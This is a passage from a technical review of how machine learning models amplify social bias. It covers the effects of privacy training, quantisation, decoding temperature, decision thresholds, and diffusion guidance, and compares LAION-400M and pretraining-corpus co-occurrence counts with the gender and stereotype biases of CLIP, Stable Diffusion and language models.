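| FairFace, gender | 0.87 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Facet, gender | 4.31 | 4.48 | 6.26 |
| HAM10000, age | 4.11 | 3.52 | 3.07 |
| Fitz17k, skin type | 2.92 | 3.62 | 1.84 |

The penalty narrowed the gap on four datasets, while resampling did so on only one. But the penalty also lowered overall performance on all six, by 3.4 points on HAM10000. Many of the differences are smaller than a point. The ordinary models were hard to improve on because the team had already searched for settings that combined high accuracy with a small gap. That search is itself a training choice, and most of the specialised methods for reducing bias did not significantly outperform it.

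Resampling is a weak way to change the data because it can only repeat or drop images already in the dataset. The table therefore does not show that new photographs would have had as little effect. Even dropping images can help more than it did here, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with blond men.

### Training with privacy guarantees

Private training gives a clearer reason to expect harm to small groups. It is meant to prevent a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The standard method computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients, and adds random noise before taking a step.

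Both changes can hurt a rare group. The limit shortens the longest gradients the most, and these tend to come from examples that the model still gets wrong. A group that the model learns late has more of these examples. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so it is larger relative to a signal that comes from few examples. At the start of training in the two-weight example, the average gradient is 0.9 for the common feature and 0.1 for the rare one. Noise of 0.05 would be about 6% of the first and 50% of the second.

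*Private and Fair Machine Learning* reports that most studies support Hooker's claim that private training harms fairness, but it also describes a challenge to that claim. Researchers commonly choose the learning rate and other settings for an ordinary model and reuse them for the private one. If they choose settings that maximise the private model's own performance, it may be about as fair as an ordinary model. Some of the reported harm would then come from unsuitable settings and not from the privacy method. Like the optimiser results, these findings are about how well a model performs for each group, and a model could become less accurate for women without associating them any more closely with nursing.

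### Compression after training

Hooker made the same claim about compression. The early experiments she cited used pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant, and measured the resulting errors on rare groups. More recent research on language models focuses on quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values. Quantisation happens after training, so the training data and the training run stay the same, and any change in bias must come from the compression.

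Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed each of ten models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in five ways and compared the compressed versions with the originals on 13 bias tests. Depending on the test, the models chose between stereotyped and other answers, made decisions about people of different groups, or wrote freely.

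To see how much the scores would change from noise alone, the team randomly swapped the original and compressed models' answers to the same questions and recalculated the scores, repeating this 1,000 times. If compression had no effect, about 5% of comparisons would normally show a significant difference by chance, but 17.8% did, and 11.4% still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Stronger compression changed more scores, with about 2% changing under the 8-bit method and 9 to 13% under the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

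The changes were about as likely to reduce bias as to increase it. This would be expected if rounding acts like a small random disturbance, which should not systematically favour any group. It may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Hua and colleagues report that Marcuzzi and colleagues also found mixed results when they tested four models with seven compression methods in 2026.

Often, many answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the overall score did not change significantly. The share that switched was 13 to 14% on two of the multiple-choice tests and 21% on a test of conversations. Another language model judged the free-text answers. On some tests it was unreliable, and only 40 to 55% of the changes it reported were real, so the rates for those tests are upper limits.

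Averages also hid differences between groups. On BBQ, a test in which the correct response to an ambiguous question is that one cannot tell, compression on average reduced biased answers about short people by 1.1% and increased those about men by 1.6% across all models. For the compressed versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were −10.3% and +7%. The most extreme single results were −14.1% for short people and +18.6% for men, in two different models. With 50 compressed models and many groups, some large swings would appear by chance, so these extremes are weak evidence of how compression usually affects answers about either group.

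The effect of compression depended more on the particular test than on the kind of bias it measured. Compression had almost no significant effect on the overall scores in tests of income and credit decisions, which compare how a model treats different groups. The same was true of StereoSet, which measures stereotypes.

Most of the answers that changed were ones the original model had been unsure about. When it was very unsure, 10 to 20% of its answers changed, compared with fewer than 2% on most tests when it was confident. Hua and colleagues then trained models to be less certain before compressing them, and more of the answers changed, although this extra training may have altered the models in other ways. For the multiple-choice tests, they recorded only the option the model gave the highest probability. When there are two options, compression can therefore reverse the recorded answer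 by lowering the probability of the stereotyped one only slightly, for example from 51 to 49%.

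## From learned probabilities to outputs

A model can learn the proportions in its data exactly and still produce outputs that are more skewed than the data. Training produces probabilities, which a program must then turn into a single word, label or picture. The usual methods favour whatever is already likely. These methods don't alter the model's parameters, so changing the method can raise or lower the output bias without retraining.

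### Temperature

Suppose a language model has learned that a certain phrase continues with "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30%. Plain sampling draws the next word at random with these probabilities, so about 70% of the completions contain "she". Most programs also have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before the draw:

new probability of a word = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all words)

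At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives 84% and 16%. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding.

| Learned share of "she" | T = 1 (plain sampling) | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

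Sampling at a temperature T above zero multiplies the log odds for every phrase by 1/T, so an even split stays even and temperature cannot create a preference. If data bias perfectly predicts the learned log odds, it also perfectly predicts the output log odds, but the slope is twice as steep at T = 0.5.

Many programs also discard unlikely words. Top-p sampling at 0.9, for example, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. This leaves a 70:30 split unchanged but turns a 95:5 split into 100:0.

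In longer texts, many earlier word choices influence a character's gender, so the formula for a single choice is only a rough guide. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, write stories about people in 60 occupations. Greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only slightly, from 78.6% to 81.7%. But greedy decoding always gives the same story for the same prompt, so some prompts move to 100% female and others to 0%, and these changes can cancel out when all the occupations are pooled, as they are here. Decoding settings also had little effect on the gender shares of OLMo, an open language model that a later section examines.

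The effect also depends on what researchers measure. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that when no earlier pronoun in the prompt influenced the choice, GPT-OSS-20B's pronoun choices followed cultural stereotypes less closely at higher temperatures. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022), greedy decoding gave GPT-2 disproportionately high bias scores. But in *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021), greedy decoding scored lower than random sampling on several measures, including one of how unevenly words occur alongside male and female terms.

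### Decision thresholds

A classifier that must give one label per picture does something similar to greedy decoding. For example, a set of 100 photographs might show 70 female and 30 male cooks, with only the kitchen clearly visible in each. A model that gives each cook a 70% probability of being a woman is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the actual frequencies. But with a 50% cut-off, it labels all 100 cooks as women.

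Clearer pictures usually reduce the error in how many cooks the model labels as women. Suppose the model gives 80 cooks a 0.8 probability of being a woman and the other 20 a probability of 0.3. If it is calibrated, 64 + 6 = 70 of the cooks are women, but it labels 80 as women. The model can also label too few. With 60 cooks at 0.9 and 40 at 0.4, there are again 70 women, but it labels only 60 as women.

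*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a calibrated model, the excess share of any label is at most the average probability the model gives to wrong labels, so a perfect classifier adds no bias.

They also measured the effect in a commercial file of American voters, which contains predictions of each person's race. In North Carolina, where many voters state their race when they register, the file labelled 28.2% fewer voters as Black than had identified themselves as Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people. Badly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this, and choosing the most likely label accounted for the remaining 11.9. Choosing the most likely label undercounted people of colour in 48 of the 50 states, compared with the file's own probabilities.

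Drawing each label at random from the probabilities would remove the second part of the error, but accuracy in North Carolina would fall from 84.4% to 77.6%. Dong and colleagues instead chose all the labels together, to get as many right as possible while making the totals match the probabilities. This kept accuracy at 84.1%.

Wang and Russakovsky removed nearly all of the measured bias amplification in one image-labelling model just by moving a cut-off. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that a similar correction almost eliminated the bias effects of deleting up to 90% of a network's weights. Some of the harm attributed to compression may therefore come from keeping a cut-off that no longer suits the compressed model.

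### When the output program reverses a lean

Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Before such a model wrote a story, they could read the probability it assigned to the protagonist being a woman. For a story about a manager, the model LLaDA assigned a probability of 66%, but with its default settings only 21% of the stories had a female manager.

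At each step, the default program draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. If it draws the less likely pronoun, it will probably discard it and draw again later. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3, which would reduce an option's probability from 40% to 22%.

This cannot explain the result for managers, because a woman was the more likely option there. But the program also fills in the blanks with the most confident predictions first, and these early words tended to make a man more likely before any pronoun appeared. The effect grew when the program filled in more blanks at once. For prompts where the model initially gave men and women almost equal probability, the share of male protagonists rose from 55% with one word per step to 80% with four.

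Across the 60 occupations, the log odds of a female protagonist in the stories rose 1.80 times as fast as the model's initial log odds, partly because of the temperature of 0.5. Che and colleagues varied the program while keeping the parameters the same. When the program chose which blanks to fill without looking at the words it had drawn, the slope was still 1.53. When they drew the protagonist's gender first, using the initial probability, and let the program write the rest of the story, the slope fell to 1.04.

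### Guidance in image generators

Image generators have a setting with a similar effect to low temperature. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one diffusion network to predict the noise in a picture both with and without a prompt, by leaving out the prompt at random during training. At each step of generating a picture, the program combines the two predictions:

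guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the prompt − w × prediction without it

The guidance strength, w, is zero for no guidance. Higher values exaggerate whatever the prompt changes. In the idealised theory, the probability of a picture is then proportional to

p(picture | prompt) × p(prompt | picture)^w

The second factor favours pictures that are easy to recognise as matching the prompt. This makes the results clearer but less varied. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could be harmful where the data underrepresent some groups.

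A simplified example shows the effect on a 70:30 split. Suppose women make up 70% of the pictures of nurses and half of all pictures, and that within each gender every picture is equally easy to recognise as a nurse. The odds of a woman are then

(odds among nurses)^(1 + w) / (odds among all pictures)^w

The share of women in pictures of nurses rises from 70% without guidance to 84% at w = 1 and 93% at w = 2. But if women made up 80% of all pictures, the share would fall to 58% at w = 1. Guidance exaggerates how nurses differ from people in general, so it can shrink a majority as well as enlarge it.

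*Stay Fair!* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in real generators. Guidance amplified a bias less when the model had a similar bias with and without the prompt. In FLUX.2, a recent generator, bias increased with guidance. Other researchers had retrained a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to be fair at one guidance strength, but its outputs drifted from the intended proportions at other strengths.

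*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) shows that the formula above is only approximate, because guidance acts at every step and not just on the finished picture. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses the effect at each stage for classes that contain a common and a rare type. At first the picture is almost pure noise, and the network can estimate only the average of the class. Guidance strengthens the pull towards this average, which lies closer to the common type. By the time the two types separate, few pictures are still close enough to the rare one to become examples of it. In the last stage, guidance draws pictures of the same type closer together and removes fine variation. In the paper's experiments with large image generators, strong guidance likewise reduced overall variety when applied early and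 variety in the details when applied late.

### Changing the bias of a fixed image model

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested how much such settings matter by varying them while keeping each trained model fixed. They defined bias as the share of bias-aligned samples, which are pictures where an attribute such as gender or colour is the one that usually goes with the requested class. If 90% of the sevens in the training data have a rose background, the data bias for sevens is 0.9, and a model that generates 95% of its sevens with a rose background amplifies that bias.

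They trained models on three datasets. In Biased MNIST, each handwritten digit has a usual background colour, and in Multi-Color MNIST it has one on the left and another on the right. In BFFHQ, a dataset of faces, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. They also generated portraits of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which other developers had trained. They measured the colours in the digit images directly and used another model to classify whether each face was male.

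Stronger guidance increased the bias in BFFHQ and in a two-class version of Biased MNIST. In some settings, the same model was less biased than its data with weak guidance and more biased with strong guidance. Biased MNIST with all ten digits was an exception, because strong guidance made the usual colours of the digits 0 to 5 more common but those of 6 to 9 less common, and the grey of the nines disappeared. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes colours away from the average of all the pictures, which is grey. This is the same mechanism as in the example where most people in the pictures were women.

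The number of steps also affected bias. In one model trained on Biased MNIST, more steps raised the bias from 0.46 to 0.74, with little visible change in digit quality. The paper is inconsistent about how biased that model's training data were, so it is unclear whether 0.74 counts as amplification. In Stable Diffusion, the bias rose from 0.949 to 0.987, so the share of portraits that went against the stereotype fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. Picture quality soon stopped improving, but the bias kept rising. The bias of the training data was not known, so this increase is not necessarily amplification.

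Some programs add fresh noise to the picture between steps. More noise increased the bias, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce more rare pictures and so reduce the bias. In the small models, the number of steps generally affected the bias only when the program added noise. On Biased MNIST, noise had almost no effect at the very beginning, before the colour was settled, or near the end, when only details remained. The researchers suggest that noise can move a picture onto a different path, usually one towards the more common colour because there are more such paths, but they did not test this explanation directly.

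### Separating training from sampling

These results affect how to interpret reports of amplification. A study that compares only the training data with the finished outputs counts the effects of temperature, cut-offs and guidance as effects of training. If the model provides probabilities, researchers can split the difference into two parts:

output share − data share = (average probability − data share) + (output share − average probability)

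Part of the gap between the training data and a model's outputs arises in training, and the rest arises afterwards, when an output rule turns the model's probabilities into outputs. For example, if women make up 70% of the data, the model gives them an average probability of 72%, and they make up 84% of its outputs, then training added 2 percentage points and the output rule added 12.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) compared bias amplification in a model's probabilities and in its top labels, using the activity photographs in which Zhao and colleagues had first found amplification. The average was 0.032 in the probabilities and 0.097 in the top labels, so about two thirds of the amplification in the top labels came from having to choose a single label. When they adjusted the probabilities to remove almost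 all of the amplification in them, amplification in the top labels was still 0.067.

Decoding can exaggerate or hide differences between training runs, so comparing their learned probabilities avoids distortions that comparing their outputs can introduce. If one run learns a 60% share and another 65%, sampling at T = 0.5 widens the 5-point difference to about 8 points, while greedy decoding hides it by giving 100% in both cases.

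An image generator does not directly give the probability that a picture will show a woman, so researchers estimate it by generating many pictures. Kim and colleagues attribute any bias at one reference guidance strength to the model, and any change at other strengths to guidance. This split depends on the reference they choose, and it does not isolate the effects of the number of steps or the added noise. Roos and colleagues suggest that using very many steps comes closest to showing what the model has learned. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose judging a generator by its largest gap across a range of guidance strengths. Researchers who attribute extra bias to a model's design, such as the depth of a diffusion network, should likewise check that the difference persists across sampling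 settings.

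## How much of the bias of image models co-occurrence explains

Most developers of large image models keep their training data private, so outsiders can't compare the data with the models' outputs. LAION-400M, however, is a public collection of about 400 million web pictures, each paired with the caption from its website. Two widely used models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, learn from pairs like these. CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, much like word embeddings, and its training moves each picture's numbers closer to those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, generates pictures from written prompts.

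### Counting the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest test of question (a) so far in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used an object detector to find the people in the collection, then labelled each person's apparent gender with a classifier. After dropping people who appeared too small to judge, they had labels for 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures. About 42% looked male and 35% female, and the rest were unclear or mixed. On a sample of 648 pictures, the classifier and two human annotators never confused men with women, though they sometimes disagreed about whether the gender was clear.

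The team then took lists of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they collected the pictures whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the data bias as the share that showed women. The main list had 2,261 words that appeared in at least 100 captions.

For CLIP, they measured output bias by comparing the word with photographs of women and of men:

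bias = (average similarity to the women − average similarity to the men) / standard deviation of the similarity across all the photographs

If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.25 to the women and 0.23 to the men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, its bias would be 1. For Stable Diffusion, the team generated pictures from prompts like "A picture of a sailor" until they had 100 showing one person of clear gender or had made 500 attempts. They measured output bias as the share of women in these pictures.

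Who appears with a word in the training data predicts a good deal of the bias that CLIP and Stable Diffusion show for that word. A linear fit of model bias to data bias gave an R² of 0.71 for CLIP when the test photographs came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of photographs. Twelve CLIP models showed the same pattern. R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

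These figures concern gender only. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not white. Gender predictions were also weak within narrower groups of words. Nearly all of the 59 crime words tested leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but the data did not predict well which leaned most. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. The narrow range would also matter, because there is little variation to predict when nearly all the words lean the same way.

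### What the unexplained part could be

A linear fit on co-occurrence leaves 29 to 43% of the variation in bias unexplained for CLIP and about 36% for Stable Diffusion. This unexplained share does not measure the effect of training dynamics.

Some of the bias that co-occurrence doesn't explain depends on which test photographs are used, since changing them moved CLIP's R² by 14 points while the training data stayed the same. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which three of six captioning models reversed the direction of their gender bias between two sets of photographs.

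Errors in the gender labels are a less likely cause. If the classifier mislabels 5% of women and 5% of men, a true female share of 80% becomes 77% and one of 20% becomes 23%. Every share moves towards 50% in proportion to its distance from 50%, which leaves R² unchanged. Only error rates that differ from word to word would lower it, and they may differ, because the classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden, and some occupations have distinctive clothes. Chance variation among the generated pictures matters little. With 100 pictures per word, the standard error of a share is at most 5 points, so if the true shares had a standard deviation of 30 points, chance would account for less than 3% of the variation.

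Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so counts from LAION-400M only approximate its training data. But co-occurrence left a similar share of the bias unexplained in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself, so this mismatch cannot be the main explanation for both kinds of model.

Girrbach and colleagues consider indirect co-occurrence the most promising explanation. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it could work. Even if pictures of pilots show men and women equally often, CLIP may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Counting the men and women in pictures of pilots would not reveal this link.

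Researchers trained more than 150 CLIP models, some of them on data from which they had removed the correlation between gender and occupation. This reduced the models' occupational bias. For other models, they also removed the correlation between gender and objects that could link it to occupation indirectly, such as computers and briefcases. The result was worse than when they balanced occupations alone, although the bias should have fallen further if indirect links were important. The researchers suspect that their balancing method could not satisfy so many requirements at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the bias comes from indirect links.

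Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also report results that bear on question (b). On unbalanced data, longer training strengthened the association between gender and occupation, although the proportions in the data stayed the same. They also trained models on 90% original and 10% balanced data, varying which came first. Whichever came last strongly influenced whether CLIP generally preferred "man" to "woman" as a label for ordinary photographs, even when it made up only a tenth of the training. A count over the whole dataset cannot capture this effect of order. The occupational associations, however, depended on the total amount of balanced data and hardly at all on the order.

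### Why a curve adds so little

Girrbach and colleagues also tried predicting the output bias with curves. Cubic polynomials raised R² by only one to three points, and higher-degree polynomials added little more. The reason becomes clearer when the variation is split in two:

total variation in output bias = variation between words with different data shares + variation among words with the same data share

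Any function of the data share predicts the same output bias for all words with the same share, so even a perfect curve can explain only the variation between words with different shares. If output bias depended only on the data share, a flexible curve would have brought R² close to 1. R² stayed below 0.75, so most of the unexplained variation must lie among words with similar shares.

A straight line can fit well even if the models did not keep the proportions in the data. Sampling from a language model at a temperature of 0.5, for example, doubles all the log odds. Yet if the original shares are 10, 20 and so on up to 90%, a straight line still fits the new shares with an R² of 0.98. Even strong amplification of this kind lowers the line's R² by only about two percentage points, roughly what the curves recovered. Girrbach and colleagues think that Stable Diffusion's outputs follow an S-shaped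 curve, with shares pushed towards 0 and 100%. If greater depth exaggerates every majority, as it did in the diffusion models of Hakemi and colleagues, it too would mostly change the slope of the line.

Training can also have different effects on words with the same data share. Suppose women make up 30% of the training pictures for both a common word and a rare one. A model might learn the common word fully and show 30% women for it, but still show 45% for the rare word because that is the share it shows for people in general. A curve that predicts the model's share from the data share can't pass through both points, so this effect of training would count as unexplained. Adding each word's frequency as a second predictor could reveal it.

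Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for many words whose pictures in the data showed mostly women, and CLIP tended to lean male on words with an even split. LAION-400M has more men than women overall (42% to 35%), which may contribute to this. But that gap seems too small to make a mostly female word come out mostly male unless something amplifies it.

### Unusual pairs of objects

Co-occurrence also predicts mistakes unrelated to gender. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated the PMI of word pairs in LAION-400M's captions and generated 200,000 pictures, each combining something CLIP had to identify with a second object or feature. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. PMI corrects for how common each word is, so the rarity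 of individual objects doesn't fully explain the difference.

The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which corresponds to an R² of 0.94. This is not comparable with the figures for gender, because the correlation must be between averages over many pictures. CLIP either identifies an object or fails to, so results for individual pictures could not correlate this strongly with PMI. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual cases, whereas the gender analysis included the variation between individual words.

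A generator might draw unusual combinations badly, which would also lower accuracy, so Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75, but accuracy still differed by 10 points between the rarest and most common pairs. Model size made little difference. Among four CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the gap on generated pictures was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest.

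LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP to process them, showed the same pattern. On open-ended questions, its accuracy was 15 points lower when the words in the question and answer rarely occurred together. The pattern was almost identical in a version built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are private, even though the co-occurrence counts still came from LAION-400M. Co-occurrences may therefore be similar enough across large web collections that counts from one can be used for another.

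LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question commonly occurred together (a correlation of 0.77). Qu and Xie interpret this as a tendency to say yes whatever the picture shows. But the correlation covers only questions for which "yes" was correct, so LLaVA may instead have recognised familiar combinations more reliably.

### When captions and prompts differ

Measuring amplification requires comparing the size of the skew in generated pictures with its size in training pictures, which R² does not do. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) made this comparison for Stable Diffusion and 62 occupations. For each occupation, it compared 500 pictures generated from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. On average, the female share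 was 12.57 percentage points further from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures.

Much of this gap arose because the prompts differed from the training captions. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, often because the person's gender was unusual for the occupation. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. If 25 of 100 mechanics were women, removing the captions that mention gender would leave 8 women and about 52 men, so the female share would fall from 25% to 13%. A model that learned this lower share would appear to amplify bias when compared with all the captions, even though it matched the captions that, like the prompts, don't mention gender.

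The captions also differed from the prompts in other ways. Captions containing "president" were often about the heads of companies or associations, while Stable Diffusion usually generated images of a head of state for that word. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using captions without gender words, captions whose wording was closest to the prompts, and captions that met both conditions. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

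| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Closest to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest to the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Matching the texts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4. The remaining amplification was 4.35 points overall, ranging from 1.11 for the prompt "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, it was not significantly different from zero.

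The researchers then used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure is low partly because a caption that mentions a woman almost always produces a picture of one. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures were still significantly above zero. The small excess could come from training, the sampler settings, or the CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts, which was trained on OpenAI's private data.

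The matching method chose similar captions with a language model, whose similarity scores may reflect gender stereotypes. If captions from pictures of men scored higher for "engineer", the matched training pictures would look more skewed and the amplification smaller. The averages also exclude occupations whose bias changed direction between the data and the outputs. Girrbach and colleagues often saw this kind of change in words with mostly female training pictures.

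The same mismatch may explain part of the bias that Girrbach and colleagues could not predict. They counted all captions that contained a word, including those that mentioned gender, but their prompts did not mention gender. If captions mention gender more often for some words than for others, two words with the same overall female share can have different female shares among captions that, like the prompts, don't mention gender. Repeating their analysis on only those captions would test this.

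### Comparing pictures with the workforce

The best-known claims of amplification in image generators use a different baseline. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with United States labour statistics for 2021. By their measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of actual developers. All the generated flight attendants were women, although women are only a slight majority of the workforce in the labour statistics.

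These comparisons show that the pictures misrepresent the American workforce, which matters to people who see them. They cannot show that the model amplified its training data, because the gap has two parts:

output share − workforce share = (output share − data share) + (data share − workforce share)

For software developers, the total gap is 43 points. If 95% of the developers in the training pictures were white, the data would account for 39 points and the model for 4. If the training pictures matched the workforce, the model would account for all 43. Roos and colleagues make the same objection, and add that the source of the gap determines whether to change the data or the training and sampling.

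The comparison also used two different measures of race. The labour statistics record how people identify themselves, whereas Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP to classify each generated face as white, Black or Asian, whichever it most resembled.

*Social Biases Text To Image Generation* (2023) compared the outputs of Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 with labour statistics and Google image search results. Search results probably resemble a model's training data more than labour statistics do, since they are also pictures from the web, but they are not the training data itself.

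### Training on generated pictures

People post generated pictures online, and developers may train later models on them. If each model exaggerated the bias in its data, bias could grow with every generation. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested one round of this process in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They started with 2.8 million captioned pictures, replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions, and trained CLIP models on each version. They did the same with models that write captions, using the COCO photographs.

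Bias did not rise consistently as the proportion of generated pictures increased. In a picture search, CLIP's accuracy gap between age groups widened, while the gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed the same. The difference between men and women shrank on a measure of how tightly CLIP clusters each group's pictures. Half of the results for CLIP showed no clear trend.

The effect of changing the training pictures differed between the two captioning models. Chen and colleagues measured how much more easily a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from a model's captions than from human ones. With the original pictures, this excess was 1.1 for a model called ClipCap and 2.2 for a standard transformer. With fully generated pictures, it rose to 3.1 for ClipCap but was still 2.2 for the transformer.

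Chen and colleagues suggest that the original pictures were already about as skewed as the generated ones. In COCO's validation set, for example, people with lighter skin outnumber those with darker skin by nine to one. Stable Diffusion also blurred faces often, which may have made gender and age harder to learn.

Their use of the original captions probably also limited the amplification. Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification when they prompted Stable Diffusion with training captions, but short prompts without gender words produced much more skewed pictures. In their example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the generated ones. If pictures from short prompts replaced half of the originals, the next model's data would contain 17.5% women. Pictures made from the original captions would keep the share close to 25%. The prompts people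 use could therefore affect the next model's bias as much as the number of generated pictures they post.

The experiment also used less than a hundredth as many pictures as the original CLIP and covered only one round of replacement. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations in Future* (2024) simulated repeated rounds with image classifiers on small datasets. Bias again did not increase uniformly, and how it changed depended on the dataset, the classifier's architecture and the quality of the generator.

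## Corpus counts and stereotypes in language model pretraining

Some language model developers publish their training text along with checkpoints saved throughout training. Researchers can then check whether a finished model's stereotypes follow the word counts in that text, as in the studies of image models, and when during training they start to do so.

The largest study of this kind, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), measured stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints. These came from OLMo 2 (versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), Pythia (a family of models trained on the Pile) and DataDecide (a set of models that differ only in their training text).

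### Comparing sentence pairs with word counts

The team used StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. In a typical pair, one sentence describes Italy as a country full of lazy people and the other describes it as full of diligent people. The team adjusted the two sentences' probabilities for length before comparing them.

For the data side, the team counted how often the word that both sentences share, u ("Italy"), occurs within 40 words of the stereotyped alternative, s ("lazy"), and of the other one, a ("diligent"). The measure is the difference between two PMI values:

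ΔPMI = PMI(u, s) − PMI(u, a)

Adding 1 to every count keeps the value finite for words that never occur together. Write n for the number of joint occurrences and c for the count of a single word. The count of u and the size of the corpus cancel, which leaves

ΔPMI = log₂ [ (n(u,s) + 1) / (n(u,a) + 1) ] − log₂ [ (c(s) + 1) / (c(a) + 1) ]

Suppose "Italy" occurs near "lazy" 39 times and near "diligent" 9 times, while the whole corpus contains "lazy" 1,999 times and "diligent" 999 times. With one added to each count, ΔPMI is log₂ 4 − log₂ 2 = 1. "Lazy" is about four times as frequent as "diligent" near "Italy", but it is also about twice as frequent in the whole corpus, which leaves a factor of two.

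Yahia and colleagues then ranked all the pairs by ΔPMI and by the model's preference. Word frequency and sentence length could affect both rankings, so the researchers predicted each ranking from the word counts and the difference in sentence length, then correlated the residuals. The resulting correlation, ρ, is positive if models tend to prefer the stereotype where the corpus favours it. Like R², ρ doesn't measure amplification, because doubling every association would leave the ranks unchanged.

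In both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, ρ was positive on both benchmarks and for most individual kinds of bias. Its size matters more for question (a), but the paper plots ρ without stating a value and argues from its sign and significance. With 1,677 pairs in CrowS-Pairs and 2,106 in StereoSet, a correlation of 0.05 is distinguishable from zero, yet it corresponds to an R² of just 0.25%. For a kind of bias with 320 pairs, the threshold is about 0.11. ρ also has a maximum below 1, because the paper's definition scores each pair as either 1 or 0. If 60% of pairs score 1, even a ΔPMI that sorted them perfectly would reach only about 0.85. So the study shows that stereotypes in these models follow corpus counts to some extent, but it doesn't support a claim like the one for CLIP, where co-occurrence explained 57 to 71% of the variation.

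### When the stereotypes appear

There was no positive correlation at the start of training, when the parameters were random. From about step 2,000, the correlation was positive and consistently significant in both models and on both benchmarks. For OLMo 2 1B, which trained for 1.9 million steps, this was about 0.1% of the way through pretraining.

The stereotype score rose at around the same time. Yahia and colleagues place the sharpest rise in OLMo 2 1B within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining, but their detailed CrowS-Pairs scores show that most of the rise came much earlier.

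| Step | Share of pretraining | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| 30,000 | 1.6% | 57.0% |
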